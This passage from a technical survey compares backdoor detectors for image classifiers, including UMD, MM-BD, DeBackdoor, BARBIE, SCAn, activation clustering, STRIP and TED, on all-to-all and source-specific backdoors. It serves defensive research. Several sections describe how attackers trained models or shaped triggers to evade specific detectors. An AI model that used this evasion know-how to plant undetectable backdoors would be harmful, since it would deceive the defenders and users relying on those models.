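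They compared it with five other detectors, of which K-Arm came closest. K-Arm, introduced by Shen and colleagues in 2021, is named after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines, because it concentrates on the labels that look promising instead of finishing every search. For each target label it also works out which classes the trigger affects, so it can find a trigger that works on only one class. An all-to-all backdoor is in effect a set of one-to-one backdoors with the same trigger, so finding any one of them is enough to raise suspicion.

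The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method flagged.

| Label map | CIFAR-10, K-Arm | CIFAR-10, UMD | GTSRB, K-Arm | GTSRB, UMD | Imagenette, K-Arm | Imagenette, UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Several-to-several | 65% to 90% | 85% to 95% | 80% to 95% | 80% to 90% | 60% to 90% | 75% to 80% |
| All-to-all, random permutation | 45% | 95% | 75% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
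| Average over all settings | 74% | 91% | 87% | 91% | 77% | 85% |

Neural Cleanse averaged 31%, 42% and 30% on the three datasets. UMD's advantage over K-Arm is clear for the permutations and on CIFAR-10 overall. On GTSRB the averages differ by four points, which could easily be chance with 100 models, and K-Arm was better at finding all-to-one backdoors. K-Arm flags a model when a recovered trigger is smaller than some threshold. Xiang and colleagues gave K-Arm an advantage by choosing that threshold from models they already knew to be clean or backdoored, so that its false-alarm rate was 5%, whereas UMD calculated its own threshold.

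That calculation is meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but UMD flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 30%. Even at a confidence level of 99.9%, UMD still flagged one clean model in ten on each of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Those two models' scores were evidently far above the threshold, perhaps because clean models sometimes contain several natural backdoors that share a pattern.

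Xiang and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using CIFAR-10 models with the faint trigger. One version ignored transferability and looked only for unusually small patterns among the 90 pairs. It detected every backdoored model but also flagged all ten clean ones. A second version checked whether each suspicious pair transferred well to some other pair, but did not form groups. It flagged six of the ten clean models, while the full method flagged one. At a stricter threshold of 99.9% confidence, the two versions still flagged ten and three clean models, respectively.

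Unlike the other detectors in the comparison, UMD also identifies the class pairs. In the all-to-all models it flagged, it found on average 98% of the true pairs on CIFAR-10, 86% on GTSRB and 65% on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many harmless pairs it included. That omission matters little for an all-to-all backdoor but more for a map with two pairs, where one wrong pair would lead a defender to the wrong class.

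Using more clean images can make UMD worse. A pattern that has to work on many images of one class tends to pick up real features of the target class, which transfer between ordinary pairs with the same target. Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with about 15 images per class and halving the number if patterns seem to transfer between too many pairs.

### Detectors that do not need an outlier

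Some methods skip the pair search and measure something about the whole model. Their difficulty is deciding which value counts as suspicious.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, examine how far one logit can rise above the others. For each label $c$, they start from random images and change the pixels to maximise the margin

$$g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)$$

where $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The search needs no clean images and makes no assumption about the trigger's form. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real features of a class vary, so the network overfits to the trigger and can reach an unusually large margin for the target label.

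They support this with a linear model. Suppose training gives every image, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean image of class $s$ then favours $s$ over $t$ by at least $\tau$, and adding the trigger $v$ makes it favour $t$ over $s$ by at least $\tau$. The trigger's own contribution must therefore satisfy

$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\;\ge\;2\tau$$

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, Wang and colleagues fit a distribution to the margins of the other labels and estimate how likely it is to produce a value that large. This works if the other labels are clean. In an all-to-all model every label is a target, so there are no clean margins to compare against, and they call outlier detection ill-posed in this case.

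They then tested whether the margins would still be informative if a defender knew what value to expect. They trained ten all-to-all CIFAR-10 models and compared the margins of their labels with those from ten clean models. For false-alarm rates up to 0.25, the area under the ROC curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. The margins separated the two groups almost perfectly, so a defender would need only a threshold, which could be set using clean models for the same task.

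However, each of these all-to-all models had a separate trigger for every class pair. The linear argument does not apply to a single shared trigger, because no fixed shift can permute the labels. A deep network might still show large margins with a shared trigger, but this experiment does not test that.

DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, replaces the comparison between labels with a fixed standard: a model is suspicious if some trigger reaches a high success rate. The defender supplies templates, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp, and the method searches each template by trial and error. It changes the candidate trigger slightly, keeps the change if the trigger works better, and sometimes keeps a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck. Because a small improvement often changes no labels, the search follows a smoothed success rate

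$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,m(x)}}$$

where $b$ is the number of images, $m(x)$ is the lead of the desired label's score over the best other score, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the curve rises. The method needs the model's output scores and about 32 clean images, but not its weights.

For an all-to-all backdoor, Popovic and colleagues run the search on images from a single source class. Every class is a source, so any one will do, and a 43-class model needs only 42 searches instead of 1,806. With WaNet and LIRA triggers, the highest success rate found separated backdoored from clean models perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The standard threshold of 95% would not have done so, because the triggers recovered from the LIRA all-to-all models averaged only 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on GTSRB, compared with 15.8% and 10.2% for clean models. A lower threshold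 would work, but a defender with one model to judge would have to know in advance to use one.

Those clean averages are also identical for the all-to-one and all-to-all experiments, although a search restricted to one source class should find better triggers in clean models than a search over all classes. If the figures come from the search over all classes, the gap between clean and all-to-all models may be narrower than it looks.

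Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, which appeared at a security conference in 2025, compare a suspect model with models known to be clean. They cut the network at a middle layer and work only with the part after the cut. For each label they compute two artificial representations by optimisation, without images. One makes the network predict the label, and the other also pushes the remaining labels down, which should bring out any effect of a backdoor. They then mix the second kind for label $b$ with the first kind for label $k$ and find the smallest share of $k$ that changes the prediction:

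$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta:\; f_c\big((1-\beta)\,v_b+\beta\,v_k\big)=k\}$$

$f_c$ is the later part of the network. If the network keeps predicting label $b$ until the mixture is almost entirely $k$, the representation of $b$ is dominant. In a test with real images, the target of an all-to-one backdoor was abnormally dominant, while the source class of a source-specific backdoor was abnormally easy to displace. BARBIE collects these scores for all pairs, along with their averages and measures of their spread, and flags a model whose values fall outside the range seen in clean models.

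A search by pairs of classes can in principle detect a backdoor with many targets, because it doesn't need one label to stand out from the others. BARBIE detected every all-to-all model on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, and about 97% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Every all-to-all model used the input-aware attack, whose trigger varies by image, rather than a fixed patch. On the four smaller datasets, BARBIE detected 84% to 100% of source-specific models, with false-alarm rates of 0.3% to 3.7%.

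The clean models require the most resources. Zhang and colleagues used 60 per dataset, with the same architecture and training data as the suspect. Xiang and colleagues rule out such reference models in their own work, arguing that anyone who has a clean classifier for the task can simply use it. The objection is weaker for the case Zhang and colleagues have in mind, a model-sharing platform that vets many uploads. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted two settings for each dataset, and a defender facing a new dataset would have no backdoored models to adjust them on.

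DFBScanner, by Yu and colleagues, looks for unusual final-layer weights. It combines several indicators because attacks leave different traces. Some raise the target label's average weight, some raise its offset $b_t$, and others change only the shape of the weight distribution, for example by giving it a longer tail. The indicators form a vector with one score per class, which the method compares with a stored profile of clean models using cosine similarity. This comparison does not depend on one label standing out, which may help explain how the method can detect all-to-all backdoors. But cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so a backdoor that raised every class's score in the same proportion would leave the result unchanged.

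Their benchmark contains no source-specific models. They count MM-BD and BARBIE among the methods that need no images, and report that existing methods of this kind detected fewer than 64.1% of the benchmark's backdoored models. Tests in the BARBIE paper gave far higher rates, so detection rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

| Detector | What it needs | Evidence on all-to-all models | Evidence on source-specific models |
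|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | Weights, 10 to 20 clean images per class | 95% to 100% detected, one shared trigger | 80% of ten single-pair models |
| MM-BD | Weights; for all-to-all, a threshold from clean models | Margins separate well, but with one trigger per pair | 77% to 90% on CIFAR-10 |
| DeBackdoor | Output scores, about 32 clean images, trigger templates | Perfect ranking for two kinds of trigger | 74% to 100% |
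| BARBIE | Weights, clean models of the same kind | 97% to 100%, only with triggers that vary by image | 84% to 100% |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights, a profile of clean models | 97% for all-to-one and all-to-all together | Not in the benchmark |

### Single pairs

UMD looks for pairs that share a trigger, so it should miss a backdoor with only one pair. But it detected eight of ten one-to-one models on CIFAR-10, because the trigger had spread to other classes and created extra pairs with the same target. Cover samples are meant to prevent that spread, and Xiang and colleagues mention none in their training recipe. Training with about 1,000 cover samples would probably leave UMD with a group of only one pair. MM-BD's results on single-source models may not hold with cover samples either, since those models also came from ordinary poisoning.

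The evidence for DeBackdoor is stronger. It detected at least 88% of the single-pair patch models on each of the four datasets, while Neural Cleanse detected at most 23%. Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of the all-to-one patch models in the same comparison, which suggests that the single-pair triggers did not work on every class. DeBackdoor's weakest results were on GTSRB, where it detected 76% of the models with a blended trigger and 74% of those with an image filter as the trigger. It also detected every model with a naturally occurring trigger, such as a green meadow that changes the label only in pictures of rams.

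ABS is a detector that looks for neurons with an outsized effect on one label. In BARBIE's tests, it found 99% of the all-to-one patch models on CIFAR-10 but only 8% of the source-specific ones. BARBIE found 93% of the source-specific ones.

### Many classes

On one graphics card from 2018, UMD took 0.3 hours for a CIFAR-10 model, 2.5 hours for GTSRB and 4.3 hours for Imagenette. Imagenette has only ten classes, but its images are larger, and each pair took almost three minutes. At that rate, the 999,000 pairs of a classifier with 1,000 classes would take more than five years. Faster hardware and shortcuts in the search would reduce that time, but the number of pairs would still grow with the square of the number of classes.

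DeBackdoor takes about a minute to search for a patch on GTSRB, so testing all 1,806 pairs for a source-specific backdoor would take about 30 hours, compared with 42 minutes for an all-to-all backdoor. Yu and colleagues report that BARBIE needs more than five hours for 200 classes. MM-BD takes about eight minutes for Tiny-ImageNet. DFBScanner takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, whatever the number of classes, so it is a sensible first check, but it doesn't replace a test of class pairs.

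### Other triggers and adaptive attackers

A pair search depends on assumptions about the trigger. UMD's two standard searches cover patches and faint fixed patterns. For triggers blended over the image, Xiang and colleagues instead searched for a vector to add to the output of an early part of the network, and detected 90% of the models for each label map. For a clean-label attack, they detected only six of ten models. DeBackdoor similarly depends on its templates. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss an attack until somebody adds a description of it.

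An attacker who controls the training can also train the model to evade the detector. Wang and colleagues did this against MM-BD by adding the target label's margin to the training loss to keep it small. With enough weight on that term, MM-BD no longer flagged the model, but attack success and clean accuracy fell. They then trained the network to raise the other labels' margins as well. The resulting model had an attack success rate of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 88.8%, two or three points below an ordinary backdoored model, and MM-BD did not flag it. One pass through the training data took almost eleven hours, compared with 35 minutes for all of ordinary training, but an attacker who wants to plant one backdoor in a widely used model could accept that.

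Zhang and colleagues report that BARBIE detected nearly every model backdoored by two attacks they designed to evade it. One made triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network, and the other scattered them so that no single representation could stand for the backdoor. Neither attack trained the network against BARBIE's scores, so both are milder tests than the one Wang and colleagues ran on MM-BD, in which they trained the network against MM-BD's margin. Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on existing attacks with unusual triggers or label maps, but not on any that trained the network to stop patterns from transferring between pairs of classes.

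## Inspecting training data for a source-specific backdoor

A defender who trained the classifier on other people's data has copies of the trigger in that data, while someone with only the finished model has to reconstruct it. If an attacker wanted the classifier to label stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, the training set contains stop signs with that sticker labelled "speed-limit". Anyone who finds these images can see the trigger, the source class and the target class. But the images aren't marked as poisoned, and if the attacker added cover samples, the sticker also appears on correctly labelled signs.

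### Two groups under one label

Two methods from 2018 use the trained network to sort the images. The defender trains on the suspect data as usual, then collects the representations of all images that share a label. The images with the target label include both real speed-limit signs and relabelled stop signs. The network gives them the same label for different reasons, so their representations may lie in different places.

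*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compresses every representation to ten numbers, then runs 2-means on each label separately to divide its images into two groups. Since 2-means returns two groups even for a clean label, a second step has to decide whether the label is poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while poisoned ones split off a small group about as large as the set of images the attacker added. The silhouette score, which measures how well the groups are separated, was at most 0.11 for clean classes and mostly 0.15 or more for poisoned ones, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. If most of the images get a different label, they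 are probably poisoned, and that label is the source class.

The other method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each label, it finds the direction $v$ in which the representations spread most and gives each image the score

$$\tau(x)=\big((h(x)-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average representation for that label. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrains. Because the method removes that many from every label, it can clean a dataset without establishing whether anyone tampered with it.

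Tran and colleagues prove that this direction separates nearly all poisoned images from nearly all clean ones if the two groups' averages are far enough apart. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the label's images is poisoned, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the condition is

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% poisoned images, the guarantee holds only if the averages are at least 7.7 standard deviations apart, though the method can work at smaller distances.

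On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues tested backdoors that each used a single class pair and 250 or 500 poisoned images. Their method usually removed all or nearly all of these images. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut attack success from 74.2% to 2.0%. None of these attacks used cover samples.

Both methods analyse each label separately, so neither needs most labels to be clean. The main digit experiment by Chen and colleagues used an all-to-all backdoor, with triggered images of every digit $i$ relabelled as $i+1$. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. On MNIST, at least, poisoned and clean images that the network gave the same label still had distinct activations, even though the backdoor depended on the true class.

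### Activation clustering with cover samples

Cover samples make blending more likely. Tang and colleagues tested activation clustering on GTSRB models backdoored with TaCT, which uses cover samples as well as poisoned images. When they set the threshold to flag 95% of target classes, the method also flagged 77.5% of clean classes, or about 33 of the 42 in each model. At a 99% detection rate, it flagged 90.6% of clean classes. It flagged no clean classes at either rate when the backdoors were all-to-one.

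On CIFAR-10 the damage was smaller, with false-alarm rates of 21.1% and 47.8%. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail against TaCT, but give no figures.

How badly a method fails may depend on the training recipe. Tang and colleagues used a small CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, and Qi and colleagues could still pick out TaCT images under a different recipe. The safest reading is that cover samples can, but do not always, hide poisoned images from a method that examines one label at a time.

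### Class identity and shared variation

SCAn, the statistical contamination analyser that Tang and colleagues built in response, also looks for two groups under each label, but it first estimates from all the classes together how much images of one class normally vary.

It treats the representation of an image of class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

$$r=\mu_t+\varepsilon$$

The vector $\mu_t$ is the class's identity, which all its images share. The vector $\varepsilon$ is the variation, such as lighting or camera angle (here $\varepsilon$ is not the share of poisoned images). SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, as when a smile changes different people's faces in a similar way. The images with the target label then have two identities, $\mu_1$ for the clean images and $\mu_2$ for the poisoned ones, and the variation around each has the same distribution.

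The method has four steps.

1. The defender passes a small clean set through the suspect network and estimates two covariance matrices. $S_\mu$ describes how identities differ between classes, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how images differ within a class. The algorithm alternates between splitting each representation into its two parts, using the current matrices, and re-estimating the matrices from those parts.
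2. For each label in the training set, SCAn assigns the images to two groups at random and estimates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It projects every image onto the direction $S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$, which separates the two groups best if both vary according to $S_\varepsilon$. It then reassigns each image to the group on its side of the midpoint, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
3. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of the label's images, one group around $\mu_t$ or two groups around $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.
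4. SCAn flags a label if its test score is far out of line with the scores of the other labels.

The score in the third step is

$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j})^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

where $j$ is the group to which the image with representation $r$ belongs. It measures how much closer the images lie to their own group's centre than to a single common centre, with distances scaled by the normal variation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, show that for $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned images it reduces to

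$$J_t=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

The score therefore grows with the number of poisoned images as well as with their distance from the clean ones.

### An example with one number per image

Suppose each representation is a single number and the clean set gives a within-class variance of 1. The label "speed-limit" has 900 clean images centred on 0 and 100 poisoned ones centred on 5, so the common centre is 0.5. Moving from the common centre to the group centres saves a squared distance of 0.25 for the average clean image and 20.25 for the average poisoned one:

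$$J=900\times0.25+100\times20.25=2{,}250$$

The shorter formula gives the same result, $90\times25$. (A few images near the midpoint would end up in the wrong group, which changes the score by about 1%.)

If a clean label has 1,000 images centred on 0, the algorithm still splits them, this time down the middle. If the numbers are normally distributed, the halves have averages of about −0.8 and 0.8, and the score is about $250\times2.55$, or 640. By the threshold of a textbook test, that would be overwhelming evidence of two groups, but the threshold is valid only if the groups weren't chosen to make the score large. This is one reason to compare each score with those of other classes instead of using a fixed cut-off.

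The score also depends on the number of poisoned images. With 980 clean images and only 20 poisoned ones at the same distance, the true grouping would score 490, which is less than the score for an arbitrary split of the clean label.

Suppose a second feature has a variance of 100 in every class and is unrelated to the trigger. The first feature, which separates the poisoned images, has a total variance of only 3.25 under the target label. Spectral signatures uses the direction of greatest spread, so it would pick the second feature and miss the poison. SCAn divides each feature by its normal variance before comparing them. The best split along the second feature then scores 640, as in a clean class, while the best split along the first still scores 2,250. Knowing which variation is normal can therefore let a defender detect poisoned images that are invisible along a label's main directions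 of variation.

### How well SCAn detects TaCT

Tang and colleagues ran SCAn on 1,376 GTSRB models and 320 CIFAR-10 models with TaCT backdoors, using 1,000 clean test images for the first step. Each training set contained about 2% poisoned images (800 on GTSRB and 1,000 on CIFAR-10). At detection rates of both 95% and 99%, SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. At a detection rate of 99.5%, it flagged 0.19% of the clean classes on GTSRB.

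These rates come from thresholds set to reach a chosen detection rate, so a defender with one dataset may not match them exactly. They are also per class, so at 0.15%, about one GTSRB model in 16 would have a false alarm, if no model had more than one.

Tang and colleagues also tested larger problems, with four TaCT models and one clean model per dataset. The datasets included ImageNet, with about 1,000 classes, and a face collection with 647,608 identities. The target class scored orders of magnitude higher than every clean class.

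SCAn still identified the target class when the clean set was only 0.3% of the size of the training set, which on GTSRB would be about 120 images, or fewer than three per class. It also worked when up to about 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned.

The method can also run while a model is in service, updating the two groups for a class as each new image arrives. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable. Ma and colleagues object that an attacker could have passed an authentication system dozens of times by then.

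### When every class is a target

In its last step, SCAn compares the classes by computing the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse, but from the scores $J_t$ instead of mask sizes. It flags a label if the index is above $e^2$, about 7.4. (SCAn first rescales the scores, but this doesn't affect the index if the rescaling is the same for every label.) The following invented scores illustrate this for a classifier with five classes.

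| Model | Scores for the five labels | Median | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 640, 600, 625, 650, 620 | 625 | 1.1 |
| One target class | 640, 600, 2,250, 650, 620 | 640 | 54 |
| All-to-all | 2,300, 2,100, 2,250, 2,400, 2,200 | 2,250 | 2.0 |

In the all-to-all row, every label contains two well-separated groups, and every score is more than three times as high as in a clean model. But no label's score differs much from the rest, so SCAn flags none of them.

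Tang and colleagues tested models with several target classes, each with its own trigger. With a clean set of 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss some of the infected classes at eight triggers. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle triggers targeting 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes. Once more than half of the classes are infected, the median comes from a poisoned class, so more clean data does not help.

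They argue that an attacker who targets that many classes reveals the attack. In an ImageNet model with more than half of its classes targeted, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success from 99.3% to 58.4%. This protection is weak on smaller problems, where neither a separate trigger for every label nor a cyclic map usually lowers clean accuracy much.

Tang and colleagues did not test one trigger that permutes the labels. Ma and colleagues tested such a permutation, the cyclic label map, using triggers that differ from image to image. Their detector, Beatrix, ends with the same comparison between classes. The index stopped working, as the table would suggest, but the statistics behind it still worked. The raw score was much higher for most labels of the all-to-all models than for the clean labels of a model with one target.

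A defender could similarly compare SCAn's $J$ scores with those from a model trained on clean data for a similar task, but this takes more work than collecting a few clean images. Activation clustering is an easier first check for an all-to-all backdoor because it judges each label separately, though its near-perfect result comes from handwritten digits. It is weak against source-specific backdoors with cover samples, which SCAn handles well, so it makes sense to run both.

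### Whether classes really vary alike

The assumption of shared variation is most plausible for faces and road signs. SCAn also worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where classes such as ships and cats less obviously vary in the same way, so the assumption only has to hold approximately. Tang and colleagues found one visible departure from it in the face data, where identities with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes because one person's pictures formed two groups. These identities still scored well below the infected classes.

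SCAn also assumes that the variation is normally distributed. Ma and colleagues tested individual features and found that about 60% were not normally distributed. This is a mild objection, since a test on many images can reject normality over small deviations. Their detection results are a stronger objection. When each image had its own trigger, SCAn found 44% of the target classes in GTSRB models, and only 32% of its flags were correct. With fixed triggers, both figures were about 96%. In the CIFAR-10 model that they examined closely, clean and poisoned representations overlapped, so there was little distance between their averages for SCAn to measure.

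### Attacks that get past SCAn

Tang and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by adjusting the trigger step by step to lower the target class's score. After 10,000 rounds and a month on two graphics cards, the score had not fallen meaningfully. Later attackers had more success by changing how the trigger relates to the classes.

In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues applied SCAn to 100 poisoned datasets for each attack. It detected 64% of the CIFAR-10 sets and 61% of the GTSRB sets made with the ordinary recipe of poisoned and cover samples, far below the results Tang and colleagues reported. One possible reason is the amount of poison, because SCAn's score is roughly proportional to the number of poisoned images. The paper describes poisoning 5% of the source class, which would be 250 images on CIFAR-10 and about 46 in an average GTSRB class, compared with 1,000 and 800 in the earlier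 tests.

Detection fell to 35% and 31% when the trigger was fainter in the poisoned images than in the cover samples. It fell to 3% or less when the attackers built the trigger from features of the target class, which moves the poisoned images towards the clean ones. But the latter attacks also add a term to the training loss, which someone who only supplies data cannot do, and an attacker who controls the training doesn't need to hand over the poisoned data. The rates of 35% and 31% are therefore more relevant to a defender who trains the model, and they are still poor.

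Wang, Gao and colleagues don't report how often SCAn flagged clean datasets in their set-up, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught some of the backdoors it missed.

An attacker can also poison the training data without mislabeling any images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the target class and has the correct label, but its representation resembles that of a source-class image with the trigger. The paper includes a test of spectral signatures on several class pairs, with 100 poisoned images among 800 and the target class known in advance. The method removed 135 images per pair. For most pairs, none of these was poisoned, and in the best case the method found about half of the poisoned images. Inspecting the flagged images by eye would not help much either, because the poisoned ones look correctly labeled.

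### Newer detectors

Beatrix measures how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together to an image, and repeats this with the responses raised to higher powers. It learns the normal range of each value from about 30 clean images per class, then scores a new image by how far its values fall outside those ranges. Two groups of images with the same average response can differ in these joint responses, so Beatrix can separate images that SCAn cannot. On the GTSRB models with a different trigger for each image, Beatrix found 95% of the target classes, and 87% of its flags were correct.

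Ma and colleagues did not test Beatrix on a source-specific backdoor with cover samples. In the closest attack they tested, a picture combining an airplane and an automobile gets the label "bird", and neither object alone sets off the backdoor. Beatrix detected 92% of those pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is encouraging because a source-specific backdoor also requires the network to respond to a combination, but this attack has no separate trigger and no single source class.

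The two older methods also do better in some recent tests than their reputation suggests. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for datasets with unequal class sizes, tests them on the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to mix poisoned and clean representations. Activation clustering caught 92% and 88% of the poisoned images, and spectral signatures caught 86% and 84%, while wrongly flagging 6% to 10% of clean images. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, they caught only 9% and 12% respectively. The results on the first two attacks show that an attack designed to mix poisoned and clean representations may not succeed under every training recipe. Both of those attacks are all-to-one, so the results do not show how either method would do against TaCT.

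False alarms at that level are a problem when poison is rare. If 1% of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a method that catches 90% of them and flags 7% of the clean ones will flag 450 poisoned images and about 3,465 clean ones. A defender who only wants to retrain can discard them all, but identifying the source and target classes requires searching through nearly 4,000 images.

*SCR* (2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates. The method detected at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting tested on three datasets, with an average false-alarm rate below 2% on each. Every older method compared failed against at least one attack on each dataset. Against the blended attack by Qi and colleagues, SCR flagged 0.30% of clean images, while AGPD, a competing method, flagged 33.43%. SCR also flagged no class in any of the three clean training sets, which matters when a defender does not know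 whether the data is poisoned.

Before relying on a method like this for an unknown label map, a defender should run it on a TaCT dataset with about 50 poisoned images, to test whether it can find a small group that the network has blended into the target class. The defender should also run it on an all-to-all dataset, to test whether it still detects poisoning when there is no clean class to compare with.

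## Screening inputs and removing the backdoor

Screening methods examine each input to a deployed model and flag those that seem to carry a trigger. Removal methods change the model so that the trigger stops working, whether or not anyone has seen it. Many methods of both kinds rely on the trigger having the same effect on every image, so they fail when the new label depends on the true class.

### Blending and pasting

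STRIP, a screening method from 2019, blends an incoming image with a set of clean images and checks how sure the network is about the results. An ordinary stop sign blended with other signs confuses the network. If the image carries an all-to-one trigger, most of the blends still get the target label, because the trigger works whatever else is in the picture. STRIP measures the confusion by the entropy of the network's output, averaged over $N$ blends:

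$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_n)\,\log_2 p_k(x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$th blend and $p_k(x_n)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. A blend adds nothing to the sum if the network gives all the probability to one label, and one bit if it divides the probability evenly between two. STRIP flags inputs with an unusually low average entropy.

Blending weakens a source-specific trigger, because a triggered stop sign mixed with a yield sign no longer looks much like a stop sign. STRIP's inventors thought it might still work if enough of the clean images came from the source class, but of 100 images drawn evenly from 43 classes, only two or three would. To favor STRIP, Tang and colleagues blended each input only with images from the source class, although a real defender would not know which class that is. Against TaCT on GTSRB, STRIP still flagged 54.2%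 of clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of triggered ones. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the blending, which destroys some of the source class's features even when both images belong to it.

STRIP does worse against all-to-all backdoors. On GTSRB, Liu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.393 over seven attacks, so a triggered image usually looked less suspicious than a clean one. They don't explain this in detail, but a possible explanation is that the trigger adds plausible labels. The network might label a blend of two clean signs as either sign. If one of them carries the trigger, the network might also output the label that the backdoor maps either sign to. That would give four plausible labels instead of two, which raises the entropy. Flagging high entropy instead of low entropy would give an AUC of only about 0.61, and the defender would have to know the label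 map to choose that rule.

SentiNet takes the region of an image that contributed most to its label and pastes it onto other clean images. If the region changes most of their labels, it probably contains a trigger. A large patch can also change a label just by covering the object, so SentiNet pastes noise over the same area as a control and records how confident the network remains.

When Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet on TaCT, they gave the defender another advantage by assuming that it had located the trigger exactly. The triggered images were still mixed in with the clean ones, because a sticker that changes the label of only stop signs has no effect on the other 42 kinds of sign. They did not try an all-to-all trigger, which would change the label of nearly every image it was pasted onto, but to many different labels. SentiNet should therefore find such a trigger only if the defender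 counts every label change, not just changes to the label predicted for the suspect image.

### Following an input through the layers

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a network's early layers represent a triggered stop sign much like other stop signs, and only the later layers represent it like a speed-limit sign. A real speed-limit sign should be close to other speed-limit signs in every layer. The paper's method, TED, does not need the trigger to work on other images.

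The defender stores a few clean images of each class. For a new input, TED takes the predicted label and does the following at each layer $l$:

1. It sorts the stored images by the distance between their activations and those of the input.
2. It finds the nearest stored image whose class is the predicted label, and records its rank $K_l$.

The result is a list of ranks, $[K_1,K_2,\dots,K_N]$. With 860 stored signs, a real speed-limit sign might give ranks 4, 2, 1, 1, and a triggered stop sign might give 210, 150, 30, 1 (these numbers are invented). TED uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes are not comparable. A standard outlier detector, fitted to the lists from clean images, then flags any input whose list is unusual.

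To test it, Mo and colleagues built a source-specific attack called SSDT, in which a second network computes a different trigger for each image. The attacker controls training, uses cover samples, and trains the model to ignore a trigger computed for a different image. On CIFAR-10, 98.4% of triggered source-class images got the target label, while triggered images of other classes were classified correctly about as often as clean images.

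Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered images that the detector flagged, first for source-class images and then for images from other classes. The thresholds were set so that each detector flagged about 5% of images without a trigger.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100%, 1.3% | 100%, 4.0% | 100%, 0.9% |
| Beatrix | 82.5%, 4.3% | 90.0%, 46.7% | 100%, 62.6% |
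| SCAn | 44.0%, 5.0% | 36.5%, 5.0% | 99.5%, 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.5%, 4.0% | 0%, 7.0% | 0.5%, 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 2.8%, 4.5% | 6.8%, 5.0% | 5.3%, 5.0% |

STRIP flagged attack images less often than clean ones, and SentiNet flagged both about equally often. Mo and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a detector flags an image that carries the trigger but still gets its true label, which is why Beatrix does badly on two datasets. That may be too strict, because a defender would probably want to know that such an image had arrived, even though it does no harm.

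TED also works on TaCT, which uses a fixed trigger. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images, it flagged 0.75% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, about the same as SCAn. Unlike SCAn, which needs a series of triggered images, TED can evaluate the first one.

The same reasoning should apply to an all-to-all backdoor, since a triggered image of class $i$ starts among images of class $i$ and ends among those of class $i+1$. This remains a prediction, because each backdoor in the main experiments has only one target label.

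To use TED, the defender needs access to the activations inside the network. False alarms can also add up, since a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs would raise about 500 a day in a system that reads 10,000 signs a day. The choice of layers matters more in shallow networks. On a four-layer network with a backdoor that responds to a combination of objects, TED's AUC was 0.74 when it used only the convolutional layers and 0.98 when it used all the layers.

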